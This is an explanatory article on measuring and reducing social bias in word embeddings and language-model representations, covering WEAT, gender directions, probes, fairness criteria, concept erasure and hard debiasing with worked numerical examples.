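# Eliminating or mitigating bias in learned representations, and how much remaining bias is acceptable

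## What is a learned representation, and how is bias in it measured?

A learned representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a text, an image or a person. A training procedure sets these numbers from data so that items with similar patterns in the data get similar numbers. Other programs, such as search engines, translation systems and tools that sort job applications, then take the vectors as input. Because the data come from people, the vectors also pick up social associations. For example, the vector for "nurse" tends to lie closer to the vector for "woman" than to the vector for "man".

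Researchers have built many methods for removing or weakening such associations, but later tests have kept finding that some of the association remains. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), still lists eliminating bias from word embeddings as an open problem. It is therefore unclear whether bias can be removed completely, what would be lost in doing so, and how much bias is acceptable in practice. Answering these questions requires specifying what is being measured, and the usual measures of bias capture rather different things.

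### From neighbouring words to vectors

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. The simplest way to turn this observation into numbers is to count how often each other word appears within four words of a given word in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin do this with Wikipedia. Using only the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", they represent "cherry" as (442, 8, 2), "digital" as (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" as (5, 3982, 3325).

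The standard measure of how alike two such vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides this by the vectors' lengths, because frequent words have long vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information", and 0.996 for "digital" and "information". Two words can have a high similarity without appearing next to each other, as long as they share neighbours.

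Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros, so in practice people use a word embedding, a table that gives each word one fixed vector of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers. The program word2vec builds such a table by learning to predict which words appear near each other. It starts with random numbers for every word. When it meets "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it shifts the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" so that their dot product rises, and shifts "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random, say "aardvark" and "seven". It estimates the probability that a word with vector $c$ is a real neighbour of a word with vector $w$ as $1/(1+e^{-c\cdot w})$, and training improves that estimate over the whole corpus. After training, people keep the vectors and discard the predictions. GloVe, another common embedding, builds the same kind of table from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities.

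This procedure uses the same rule to adjust the vector for "nurse" whether the word appears near "hospital" or near "she". Embeddings can even exaggerate gender associations. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which gendered words were more gendered in the vectors than in the text.

### Vectors that change with the sentence

A word embedding has a single vector for "mouse", whether the text is about rodents or computers. Language models instead compute a different vector for the word in each context. They pass a text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every word (or piece of a word) from the vectors of the words around it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. BERT, an influential language model, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*), so a sentence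 of ten word pieces produces 120 vectors. Models that generate text work similarly, except that each word's vector depends only on the words before it.

This makes bias harder to measure, because "nurse" no longer has a single vector. The researcher has to choose a layer and some sentences. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, used the last layer and averaged over up to twenty sentences containing the word, which is reasonable but not the only option.

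### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known measure of bias in vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is based on a psychology test called the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the IAT, people sort words by pressing one of two buttons as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT, which uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

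The test needs two equally long lists of target words, $S$ and $T$ (flowers and insects), and two lists of attribute words, $G$ and $H$ (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word $w$ gets an association score, its average similarity to one attribute list minus its average similarity to the other:

$$s(w,G,H)=\operatorname*{mean}_{g\in G}\cos(w,g)-\operatorname*{mean}_{h\in H}\cos(w,h)$$

The test statistic adds up these scores over $S$ and subtracts their sum over $T$:

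$$s(S,T,G,H)=\sum_{w\in S}s(w,G,H)-\sum_{w\in T}s(w,G,H)$$

To see whether chance could produce a value that large, one deals the target words into two equal piles in every possible way. The share of deals with a larger statistic is the p-value. The effect size, which is what most papers report, divides the gap between the two lists by the spread of the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w\in S}s(w,G,H)-\operatorname{mean}_{w\in T}s(w,G,H)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in S\cup T}\,s(w,G,H)}$$

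As a toy example, suppose the vectors have two entries, $G$ contains only "he" = (1, 0), and $H$ contains only "she" = (0, 1). Let $S$ contain the occupations "engineer" and "mechanic", and $T$ the occupations "librarian" and "nurse".

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| mechanic | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
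| librarian | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| nurse | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The mean score is 0.44 in $S$ and −0.44 in $T$, a gap of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so $d$ is about 1.76, close to the highest possible value of 2. The p-value is useless here because there are only six ways to split four words into two equal lists. With eight words in each list, there would be 12,870 ways.

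If an intervention shrinks all four scores to a tenth of their size, the gap falls to 0.088 and the standard deviation to 0.05, but $d$ is still 1.76. A large effect size means that the two lists separate cleanly, but it is a poor guide to how strong any single association is. This is a problem when people use it to judge whether debiasing worked.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words of web text. For flowers and insects, they found an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original IAT with 32 people. European-American names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did, with an effect size of 1.41 (1.17 in people). Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81 (0.72 in people). They reproduced every IAT result they tried. They chose tests for which word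 lists existed and had to drop some names that were too rare in the corpus, but neither seems likely to explain such a consistent pattern. The two sets of effect sizes are not on the same scale because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, so 1.81 against 0.72 does not mean that the vectors are more sexist than the public.

The same paper also scored 50 occupation words by how much closer each was to female words than to male words, and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, which suggests that the gender association of "nurse" or "programmer" largely reflects who does the job rather than measurement error. But a correlation only shows that the two quantities rise together, so the vectors could still overstate every gap, and Jurafsky and Martin report that embeddings do overstate them.

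### How far to trust a WEAT score

The result does not depend on a single embedding. In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues repeated all the tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and the effects were again large and significant. But Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that scores do depend on the word lists and on how frequent the words are in the corpus.

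A worse problem arises in some language models, whose vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Cosine similarity is informative only if the vectors spread out in all directions. Ono and colleagues drew 2,000 random vectors from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and found an average cosine of 0.997, which means that almost any two vectors count as similar. The average in GloVe was 0.192. They then rescaled the vectors of seven models so that they varied equally in every direction, and ran the ten standard WEAT tests before and after. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 that lost it concerned names associated with racial groups. In the raw GPT-2 vectors, weapons came out as more pleasant than musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. After rescaling, the effect reversed to 1.05, as any IAT would predict.

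The correction also brought GPT-2's word similarities much closer to human judgements. On one standard list of word pairs, the rank correlation rose from 0.263 to 0.620, which suggests that the correction is not just creating artefacts of its own. An uncorrected WEAT score from a language model is therefore weak evidence for or against bias.

Bias scores are also hard to compare when the model changes between measurements. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) examines SEAT, the version of WEAT for whole sentences, and warns that further training moves the vectors to different regions of the space. The score may then change because the vectors moved, even if the bias stayed the same.

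### Directions and probes

Bias can also be measured along a gender direction instead of by comparing lists. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector $g$ that points from male to female. The projection of a word $w$ onto it, $w\cdot g/\|g\|$, measures how far the word lies in that direction, and is positive on the female side. In the toy example, $g$ is (−1, 1). With all words scaled to length 1, "nurse" has a projection of 0.48 and "engineer" −0.48. These are the scores from the table with the sign reversed, divided by the length of $g$. In a real embedding, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female extreme and "maestro" and "skipper" at the male extreme.

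Both methods require the researcher to know which words to look at, whereas a probe needs only labelled examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations. Here $X$ denotes the representation and $A$ the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. To probe for sex in the vectors of 10,000 short biographies, a researcher could train a classifier on most of them, have it predict the sex of the remaining people, and compare its accuracy with that of a constant guess. If 60% of the people are men, always guessing "man" is right 60% of the time. A probe with 95% accuracy would therefore show that $X$ encodes $A$, while one with 60% accuracy would give no evidence that it does.

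Belinkov's review describes limitations of probing, two of which matter especially for bias. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the representation, but not that any system uses it. A failed probe may just be too weak to detect the information. Many probes are linear, meaning that they add up the vector's entries with fixed weights and apply a threshold, and a more flexible classifier can detect information that a linear one misses.

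A probe's score also depends on the text used to test it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures linear probes by their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC was 1.0 in counterfactual tests, which change only the marker of a group, but between 0.55 and 0.75 in realistic tests. A high score on counterfactual tests can therefore be a poor guide to how detectable the attribute is in ordinary text.

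### From the vectors to the decisions

WEAT, projections and probes measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in the representation itself. Extrinsic bias is bias in the decisions or errors of a system that uses the representation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues illustrate it with programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. A program that gets this right when the pronoun is "he" but wrong when it is "she" has an extrinsic bias, whether or not its vectors are biased.

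For decisions about people, most of the discussion concerns three criteria. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a program uses the vectors of 200 job applicants to decide whom to invite. Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the program invites the applicant and $Y=1$ that the applicant is qualified.

| | Qualified, invited | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, invited | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
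| 100 men | 45 | 15 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 women | 30 | 10 | 6 | 54 |

Demographic parity requires the rate of positive decisions, $P(\hat Y=1\mid A)$, to be the same across groups, in this case men and women. The program violates demographic parity because it invites 49 of the 100 men and 36 of the 100 women.

Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. The program invites 45 of 60 qualified men and 30 of 40 qualified women, 75% in both cases. It invites 4 of 40 unqualified men and 6 of 60 unqualified women, 10% in both cases, so it satisfies equalized odds. Equality of opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only equal true-positive rates.

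Calibration by group applies to programs that give each person a score before anyone makes a decision. It requires that a given score correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. Suppose 80 men and 50 women receive a score of 0.7. If 56 of those men (70%) turn out to be qualified, then 35 of the women should be too. Calibration can't be checked from the table because it contains no scores. When the groups differ in how many people are qualified, an imperfect program cannot in general meet all three criteria.

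The program in the table invites fewer women because the hypothetical pool contains fewer qualified women. Whether that justifies the gap depends on where the label $Y$ came from. If $Y$ records the ratings of past managers who underrated women, a program with equal error rates measured against $Y$ will preserve their bias.

### Three facts under one name

"Bias" can mean information about an attribute in a vector, a stereotyped association, or a decision that treats groups differently. Caliskan and colleagues distinguished some of these meanings. They used "bias" in the machine-learning sense of prior information, which any intelligent system needs, "stereotyped" for bias that comes from parts of human culture that lead to harm, and "prejudiced" for actions based on stereotyped bias.

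Encoding an attribute such as sex in a vector is often harmless and sometimes intended. The vector for "sister" should encode sex, and so should the vector for a medical record. Probes detect only whether the attribute is encoded. A probe may predict sex from the vectors of a set of biographies with 95% accuracy even though those vectors don't link either sex with careers or the home. WEAT and projections measure such stereotyped associations, which may be present in a spam filter without affecting any decision about men or women. Detecting unequal decisions requires comparing the system's outputs across groups.

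The three are still related. If a program decides whom to invite from the vector alone, and it invites men and women at different rates, the vector must carry some information about sex, because the decision helps predict a person's sex. But the vector can also carry that information when the program invites men and women at the same rate.

Bias measured in word vectors can match bias in a system's output. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and when Caliskan and colleagues tried Google Translate for their preprint, it translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "He is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". Across 50 occupation words, the gender association of the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun would appear. Jurafsky and Martin would count this as a representational harm, which demeans or ignores a group, rather than an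 allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly. Similar vectors could cause allocational harm in a program that ranks job applicants.

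## What is the difference between eliminating bias and mitigating it?

Eliminating a bias means reducing a stated measure of it to zero, and mitigating it means reducing that measure without reaching zero. Neither word is informative unless we know what is being measured, because a project can eliminate one of the three kinds of bias distinguished above (information, association or unequal decisions) while barely reducing the others.

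Mitigation also raises the question of how much is enough. An employer who cuts the gap between men's and women's invitation rates from 20 percentage points to 10 has mitigated it. The remaining gap is acceptable if it is within the tolerance, which is the largest residual bias that a stated rule accepts.

| Target | Elimination | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about sex in applicants' vectors | The vectors give no clue to anyone's sex | Any clue is weaker than a stated limit | Train several kinds of probe and try them on new applicants |
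| Association of "nurse" with women | "Nurse" lies exactly as close to "he" as to "she" | The difference in closeness stays within a stated limit | Compare cosines or projections, or run WEAT on whole lists |
| Influence of sex on invitations | The gap between men and women is zero on the chosen criterion, such as equal true-positive rates | The gap is at most, say, two percentage points | Compare the program's decisions across groups |

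Researchers have pursued goals that fall in different cells of this table. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) quotes the goal that Zemel and colleagues set for fair representations in 2013, which was to remove any information that could identify a person's group while keeping as much other information as possible. This goal is elimination in the table's first row. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) argues for a weaker goal for language models, in which associations between an attribute and an outcome can stay as long as the model is about equally confident whichever group a person belongs to.

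### Measuring information in bits

The first row has a standard formal version. The mutual information between the altered vectors $Z$ and the attribute $A$ is the amount by which seeing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, on average:

$$I(Z;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid Z)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ before seeing the vector, and $H(A\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left after seeing it, both in bits. If half the applicants are women and $A$ is an applicant's sex, $H(A)$ is one bit, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A vector with an entry that is 1 for women and 0 for men reveals the whole bit. If the vectors allow a guess that is right 90% of the time for every applicant, they carry 0.53 bits of information about sex. At 60% they carry 0.03 bits, and at 50% they carry none.

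*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as $I(Z;A)=0$. In the looser version, some small amount $\epsilon$ may remain, and the task is to find a function $f$ that solves

$$\max_f\, I(Z;X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z;A)\le\epsilon,\qquad Z=f(X)$$

The quantity to maximise, $I(Z;X)$, is the information that the altered vectors keep about the original ones. Without this objective, replacing every vector with random numbers would solve the problem, because it would remove all information about sex, along with all other information.

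A tolerance in bits is harder to interpret than it looks because it is an average. Vectors that carry 0.03 bits of information about sex might let someone guess each person's sex with a 60% chance of being right. They might also reveal the sex of three people in a hundred with certainty and nothing about the other 97. Someone worried about privacy would probably find the second case much worse.

Eliminating bias from the representation $Z$ guarantees demographic parity in any program that bases its decisions on $Z$ alone. But *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that fair outcomes do not require complete erasure.

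For associations, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the choice of degree into the measure itself. Given a list $N$ of words that ought to be neutral and a gender direction $g$, they define

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

With $c=1$, this is the average size of the words' gender component, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations in vectors trained on Google News. With $c=0$, a word counts as 1 if it has any gender component, however small, and 0 if it has none. They suggest $c=0$ for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

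### Zero on one test and far from zero on another

Mutual information is difficult to estimate from a limited number of examples, so people usually use probes instead. "Eliminated" then means that one kind of probe failed on one measure for one set of people.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) turned photographs of celebrities into vectors with four image models and chose 85 pairs of attributes, each with one to predict and one to hide. They then applied LEACE, a method that makes the average vector the same for photographs with and without the hidden attribute. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the hidden attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while a small neural network averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

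Someone who reported only the 0.5 score could truthfully say that LEACE had eliminated the attribute. But LEACE guarantees that score on the data used to fit it, so the score is not evidence of success.

The choice of measure can also hide a bias. Suppose 90% of applicants are men, and the vectors divide the applicants into two halves, one 98% male and the other 82% male. No probe can beat the 90% accuracy of guessing "man" for everybody, because "man" is still the best guess in both halves. Yet the vectors carry about 0.06 bits of information about sex.

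Measured leakage also depends on which patients are compared. He and colleagues also used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task label $Y$ was a collapsed lung, and the attribute $A$ to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. The two often occur together, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker who had only the vectors reached 0.804. Although this is lower, the vectors still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. When the attacker also knew the diagnosis and the comparison was only among patients who shared it, the AUC was 0.771, where 0.5 is chance. This is conditional leakage, the information about $A$ that a representation still gives among cases with the same task label. The exact figure is uncertain because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, but its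 estimated range is well above 0.5.

Even when $I(Z;A)=0$, $Z$ can leak $A$ conditional on another variable. Suppose half the applicants are women and half of each sex are qualified. Let $Z$ be 1 for qualified men and unqualified women, and 0 for everyone else. Each value covers as many men as women, so $Z$ alone gives no information about sex. But anyone who knows whether an applicant is qualified can determine the applicant's sex from $Z$. The mutual information between $Z$ and sex is zero overall but one bit among applicants with the same qualification status.

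Readers can therefore check a claim of elimination only if it specifies the measure, the predictors and the population. For example, "No linear probe had an AUC above 0.5 on the 10,000 biographies used to fit the method" is checkable, but it is a much weaker claim than "we eliminated gender bias".

### Associations worth keeping

Some associations, such as those of "mother" and "ovarian cancer" with women, should stay even if they are easy to remove. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) warns that removing all demographic information from a language model risks destroying recognition abilities it needs. It also says that many existing methods lack the controls to tell such recognition from a harmful stereotype.

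Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep the associations that belong to a word's definition and remove the rest. To see how people would sort these associations, they generated 150 pairs of words that differ in the embedding roughly as "she" differs from "he", and had ten crowd workers judge each pair. At least five workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate, including "mother–father" and "ovarian cancer–prostate cancer". At least five rated 29 as stereotyped, including "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon". They used only workers in the United States because stereotypes vary with culture. The five-vote threshold is a convention, and a different panel or threshold would have changed how some pairs were classified.

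The definition test works well for "mother" but is harder to apply to "nurse". The association of "nurse" with women tracks employment statistics, so one could call it a fact worth keeping. Hal Daumé, who works on language technology, disagreed in a comment on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the preprint by Caliskan and colleagues. He wrote that gender may be correlated with "doctor" or "nurse" but is not part of what either word means. Joanna Bryson, a co-author of the preprint, replied that a term's meaning is simply the expectations people have about its use. On her view the association is part of the meaning, though she conceded that calling all bias meaning might go too far.

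Treating text as a record of facts, which *Language bias and black sheep* (2016) criticises, is also risky because people tend to leave out what is expected. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so simple counting would make nursing look like a male job. Word embeddings get this case right, but they may still get others wrong.

An accurate association can still do harm. In another example from the same paper, someone uses a search engine to find computer science students at a university, and two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the vectors place male names closer to computing terms than female names, the search engine ranks John's page higher. The association may reflect real enrolment figures, but it gives the searcher no information about Mary herself.

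So deciding what to remove is a value judgement, and someone has to make it. Caliskan and colleagues note that people attach more stigma to mental illness than to physical illness, and they found the same pattern in word vectors. They ask whether this is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. Bryson (2016) raised the same worry about debiasing in general. Editors, academics and bodies such as the Académie française have long tried openly to steer language. She asked whether people now want technology companies to set the norms, and whether the law would regulate them.

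### Correcting the vectors or the decisions

In their 2016 preprint, Caliskan and colleagues go further and argue against altering the vectors at all. They divide an AI system into perception and action, and say that debiasing changes how the system perceives the world, whereas the harm comes from how it acts on what it perceives. They call debiasing "fairness through blindness" and prefer awareness, in which the system keeps the information and follows explicit rules about when not to use it.

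Their main example is a set of historical job advertisements. A program that ranks today's applicants should not use the link between occupations and gender. A program that infers from old advertisements whether mostly men or mostly women did a job needs that link. Because both programs could use the same vectors, the researchers conclude that remedies must fit the application. MIT Technology Review (2016) quotes Arvind Narayanan, another of the co-authors, describing such associations "not as a bug but a feature" for this reason. The preprint adds that prejudice can return through proxies (other features that correlate with an attribute such as gender), and that changes made deep in a representation are hard to revise when ideas of fairness change.

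The job advertisement example shows that no single set of vectors suits every purpose, but the case for relying on rules at the point of decision is weaker. In the preprint, Caliskan and colleagues support it by noting that people can behave better than their implicit biases, and they cite a laboratory study in which those biases did not predict how cooperatively people acted. But the version published in 2017 also describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer, so awareness evidently did not stop those employers. Caliskan and colleagues admit that their approach has no straightforward algorithm and would take a long research programme. In the main text of the 2017 version, they drop the argument about blindness, describe their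 work as complementary to that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and recommend spelling out what behaviour is acceptable.

The main reply is that correction left to the people who use the vectors may never happen. Many systems are built on word embeddings, as Brookings' *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing* describes, and the people who build those systems are rarely the people who made the vectors. Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, reads the preprint as an argument for debiasing vectors when people use them rather than when someone distributes them. He grants that this might be right but thinks no one would do it in most cases. He adds that telling engineers to consult ethicists first would amount to telling them to do nothing. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* supports his view, noting that developers don't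 typically compare embeddings before choosing one.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) turns this reply into a method. A data owner sells representations to vendors, some of whom are indifferent to fairness while others want to discriminate. During training, the owner simulates the indifferent vendors with a program that performs an ordinary prediction task, and the hostile ones with an adversary that tries to exploit the protected attribute. The adversary has to be strong, or the owner will underestimate what a hostile vendor could do. Even then, the method limits only what a vendor can extract from the vectors, and a vendor who also has applicants' names can use those to discriminate.

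ConceptNet's developers debias its public word vectors before release because they cannot know how people will use them. They acknowledge that this is not sufficient and tell users to test the outputs of their own systems as well. Such a publisher can also keep the original vectors available for historians and others who need them, which would answer much of the objection about blindness while protecting users who keep the default.

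## How was gender bias first removed from word embeddings, and what remained?

In 2015 Schmidt proposed removing all gender from a word embedding by deleting one direction of the space for each pair of gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues independently developed a similar but more selective method, so that "nurse" would lose its gender while "sister" kept it. Their method, usually called hard debiasing, became the standard comparison for later work. It removes almost all gender bias as they measured it. In 2019, however, two researchers trained a classifier on vectors debiased this way, and it correctly predicted the original gender leaning of almost nine in ten strongly biased words.

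### Finding the gender direction

Hard debiasing starts from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gives ten difference vectors. These are not all parallel, because words also have uses unrelated to gender ("oh man", "man the station") and the counts behind the vectors are noisy. To find a shared direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In their 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, a single direction accounted for most of the variation. They scaled it to length 1 and used it as the gender direction $g$.

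They also checked whether such pairs capture what people mean by gender. Crowd workers suggested words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing". Labeling each word by whether it lay closer to "she" or "he" matched the crowd's label for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The gender direction therefore predicts both kinds of association well but doesn't distinguish them, so the method needs a separate list of words that should keep their gender.

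To list the gender-specific words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "son" and picked out 218 clear cases by hand. They then trained a linear classifier on these cases and used it to find similar words in the full vocabulary of three million. This gave 6,449 gender-specific words, and they treated all the others as neutral. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, later tested this kind of classifier on 704 words, half of them gender-specific, and it found only 59% of the gender-specific ones. If the classifier misses a gender-specific word, the method treats it as neutral and removes its gender component, as it does for "nurse".

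### Neutralizing, equalizing and softening

The first change, neutralizing, subtracts from each neutral word $w$ its component along $g$ and rescales the result to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

This eliminates direct bias, the association of neutral words with explicitly gendered ones, since every component that the DirectBias measure averages is now zero.

"Babysit" may still lie closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words differ in other directions as well. The second change, equalizing, deals with such pairs. It averages the two vectors and removes the average's component along $g$, which leaves a vector $\nu$. The two words then become

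$$w'=\nu\pm\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

with a plus sign for one and a minus sign for the other. They now differ only along $g$, where neutral words have no component, so every neutral word is equally close to both. But this also deletes differences that someone might need. English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, and equalized vectors no longer reflect that.

The soft variant changes the vectors less. It looks for a matrix $M$ that transforms all of them at once. Let $X$ hold the original vectors as columns and $Z=MX$ the altered ones, and let $Z_N$ be the columns of $Z$ for neutral words. The method solves

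$$\min_M\ \|Z^\top Z-X^\top X\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|Z_N^\top M g\|^2$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ contains the dot product of every pair of words, so the first term adds up the squared changes in similarity between words. The second term adds up the squared gender components that the neutral words keep. The balance between the two terms is set by $\lambda$, and a very large $\lambda$ has the same effect on neutral words as neutralizing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues used $\lambda=0.2$, which mitigates direct bias without eliminating it.

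Crowd workers rated 150 "she"–"he" word pairs from the vectors before debiasing and 150 after. Hard debiasing cut the share of pairs they judged stereotyped from 19% to 6%, and the number they judged appropriate stayed about the same. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased ones with "physician". Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point with either method.

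These are good results, but the test starts from the difference between "she" and "he", which is nearly the direction the method deletes. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) found worse results for legitimate gender knowledge, using 506 analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On vectors trained on news text, hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1%.

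### Bias between neutral words

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that direct bias was only part of the problem. Even if one deleted every gendered word from the vocabulary, "receptionist" would still lie closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. They called this indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. They measured it as the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when one neutralizes both:

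$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-w'\cdot v'}{w\cdot v}$$

Here all vectors have length 1, and $w'$ and $v'$ are the neutralized versions of $w$ and $v$. For "receptionist" and "softball", $\beta$ was 67%, so gender appeared to explain most of their similarity. For "pitcher" and "softball", it was −1%, which is desirable because pitchers play softball.

Before debiasing, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line between "softball" and "football" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the change promising, but they did not measure indirect bias across the whole vocabulary because, they said, nobody knows how similar two words would be without gender.

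Their measure, $\beta$, could not have detected the bias that remained. Neutralizing a word a second time leaves it unchanged ($w'=w$), so $\beta$ is zero for every pair of neutralized words, no matter how closely they are still grouped by old stereotypes.

### Giving gender its own coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that hard debiasing carries mistakes in the list of neutral words over into the vectors, and that it deletes gender information that some fields, such as medicine, need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains vectors from scratch and reserves the last coordinate for gender. It adds two terms to GloVe's usual training objective. One pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate. The other keeps the remaining coordinates of neutral words at right angles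 to a gender direction, which the program re-estimates during training. Anyone who doesn't want the gender information can drop the last coordinate.

GN-GloVe reduced direct bias but did not eliminate it. The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in hard-debiased GloVe. But GN-GloVe was better at separating definitions from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues used each embedding to select, from four word pairs, the one most like "he" and "she". The selected pair was a stereotyped one, such as "doctor" and "nurse", in 1.4% of cases for GN-GloVe, 6.4% for hard-debiased GloVe and 10.9% for ordinary GloVe.

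### What a classifier could still recover

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods mostly hide the bias. Leaving out words that are gendered by definition, they labelled each word male or female by projecting its original vector onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then tested whether those labels could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

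The first test used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters. If debiasing had scattered the words, the clusters would match their original male and female labels about half the time. The second test correlated the number of male-labelled words among each word's nearest neighbours with the word's original bias. The third trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000.

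| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation between original bias and neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Old labels that the classifier predicts | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

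They also ran three WEAT tests, using first names to represent the two genders. After hard debiasing, the p-values were 0 for career and family words, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. All six are below the usual 0.05 threshold. The GN-GloVe value for career and family words corresponds to one of the 12,870 possible splits, so the names still matched the stereotypes almost as closely as possible. But p-values, like WEAT effect sizes, are poor measures of how strong the associations are.

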